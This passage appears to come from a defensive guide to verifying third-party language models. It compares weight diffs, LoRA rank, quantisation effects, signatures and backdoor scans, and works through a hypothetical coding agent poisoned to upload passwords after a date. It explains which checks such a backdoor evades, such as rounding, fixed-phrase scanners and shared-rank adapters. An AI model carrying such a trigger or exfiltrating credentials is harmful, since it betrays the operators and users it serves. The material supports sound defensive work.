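A company that has a trusted original can subtract the original's weights from the copy's. If the publisher claims to have changed nothing, every difference should be zero. If it claims to have changed only certain layers, the others should match exactly.

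Ordinary fine-tuning can change almost every weight, so the company has to judge whether the changes look normal. This is easier with LoRA, because the adapter's change to each matrix has limited rank, meaning that it consists of a small number of simple patterns. If the publisher says the adapter had rank 8, the company should find at most eight patterns in the change to each matrix, apart from rounding errors. A separate edit to seven neurons could add up to seven more patterns, so this check may reveal it. The check would miss a backdoor that the adapter learned in training, because that backdoor is part of the same eight patterns.

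Quantisation hides small changes to a model's weights. Suppose the weights in one block range from −0.08 to 0.08. Four bits allow 16 values, about 0.011 apart, so rounding can move a weight by up to about 0.005. If fine-tuning had changed a weight by 0.001, rounding would usually erase the change, but would occasionally move the weight to the next value, 0.011 away. A company checking the model can't tell from one weight whether rounding, fine-tuning or an attacker made it differ from the original.

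If the copy is only quantised, the company can repeat the conversion and compare the files, as described in the previous section. If it is also fine-tuned, the company should ask for the version from just before quantisation. It can then compare that version with the original and repeat the conversion separately. Without the intermediate version, the comparison mostly detects large edits.

### A company checks a contractor's model

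Suppose our company hires a contractor to adapt an open model with 8 billion weights for its coding agent. The contractor fine-tunes the model on conversations bought from a data supplier, quantises it to four bits and delivers a signed GGUF file. The contractor doesn't know that the supplier included 1,000 poisoned conversations that teach the agent to upload passwords after a certain date.

| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
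|---|---|---|
| File scan | Known malware, data added after the weights, suspicious templates | Any backdoor in the weights, and some new malware |
| Signature | An impostor's file, or a change after the contractor signed | Anything already in the model when the contractor signed it |
| Ancestry test | A model that doesn't descend from the promised original | A backdoored descendant |
| Weight comparison | Large edits, or changes in layers the contractor claims to have left alone | Backdoors learned in fine-tuning, and small edits hidden by rounding |
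| Backdoor scan | Some fixed triggers that lead to behaviour the scanner checks for | Many triggers based on dates or subjects, and unfamiliar behaviour |
| Restricted agent permissions | Forbidden commands and connections, whatever caused them | Harm within the agent's permissions, such as insecure code |

The company scans the file for executable code before loading it. The scan finds nothing because the backdoor exists only as numbers in the weights. The signature is valid because the contractor did approve this file.

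For the ancestry test, the company converts the four-bit weights back to ordinary numbers, which doesn't restore the lost precision. It should therefore first quantise a copy of the original and an unrelated model in the same way, and check that the test can distinguish them. If it can, the test should also correctly identify the contractor's model as a descendant of the original. The weight comparison then shows widespread small changes, as the company would expect after fine-tuning.

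The backdoor scan may well find nothing either. Microsoft's scanner looks for fixed phrases, but any date after the one the supplier chose triggers this backdoor. The scanner's published checks also don't cover password uploads. If the scan finds nothing, the company will have done five checks without finding a problem.

Restricted permissions can still prevent the theft. If the agent can't read the password files, it can't upload them. If it can reach only approved addresses, an upload to the attacker's server fails, and the blocked connection gives the company a reason to investigate. The company should also limit what the agent can send to approved addresses, since one credential stealer used Hugging Face to receive its data.

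The company could also ask the contractor for the training data and settings and have an auditor repeat the fine-tuning. Srivastava and colleagues designed their method for this kind of outsourced work but tested it only on much smaller models. An exact match would clear the contractor of tampering, but the auditor's model would have the same backdoor because it was trained on the same poisoned conversations. Reading the data would be more useful here. A fine-tuning set may contain only a few thousand conversations, so the company could search all of them for tool calls that the user's request doesn't explain.
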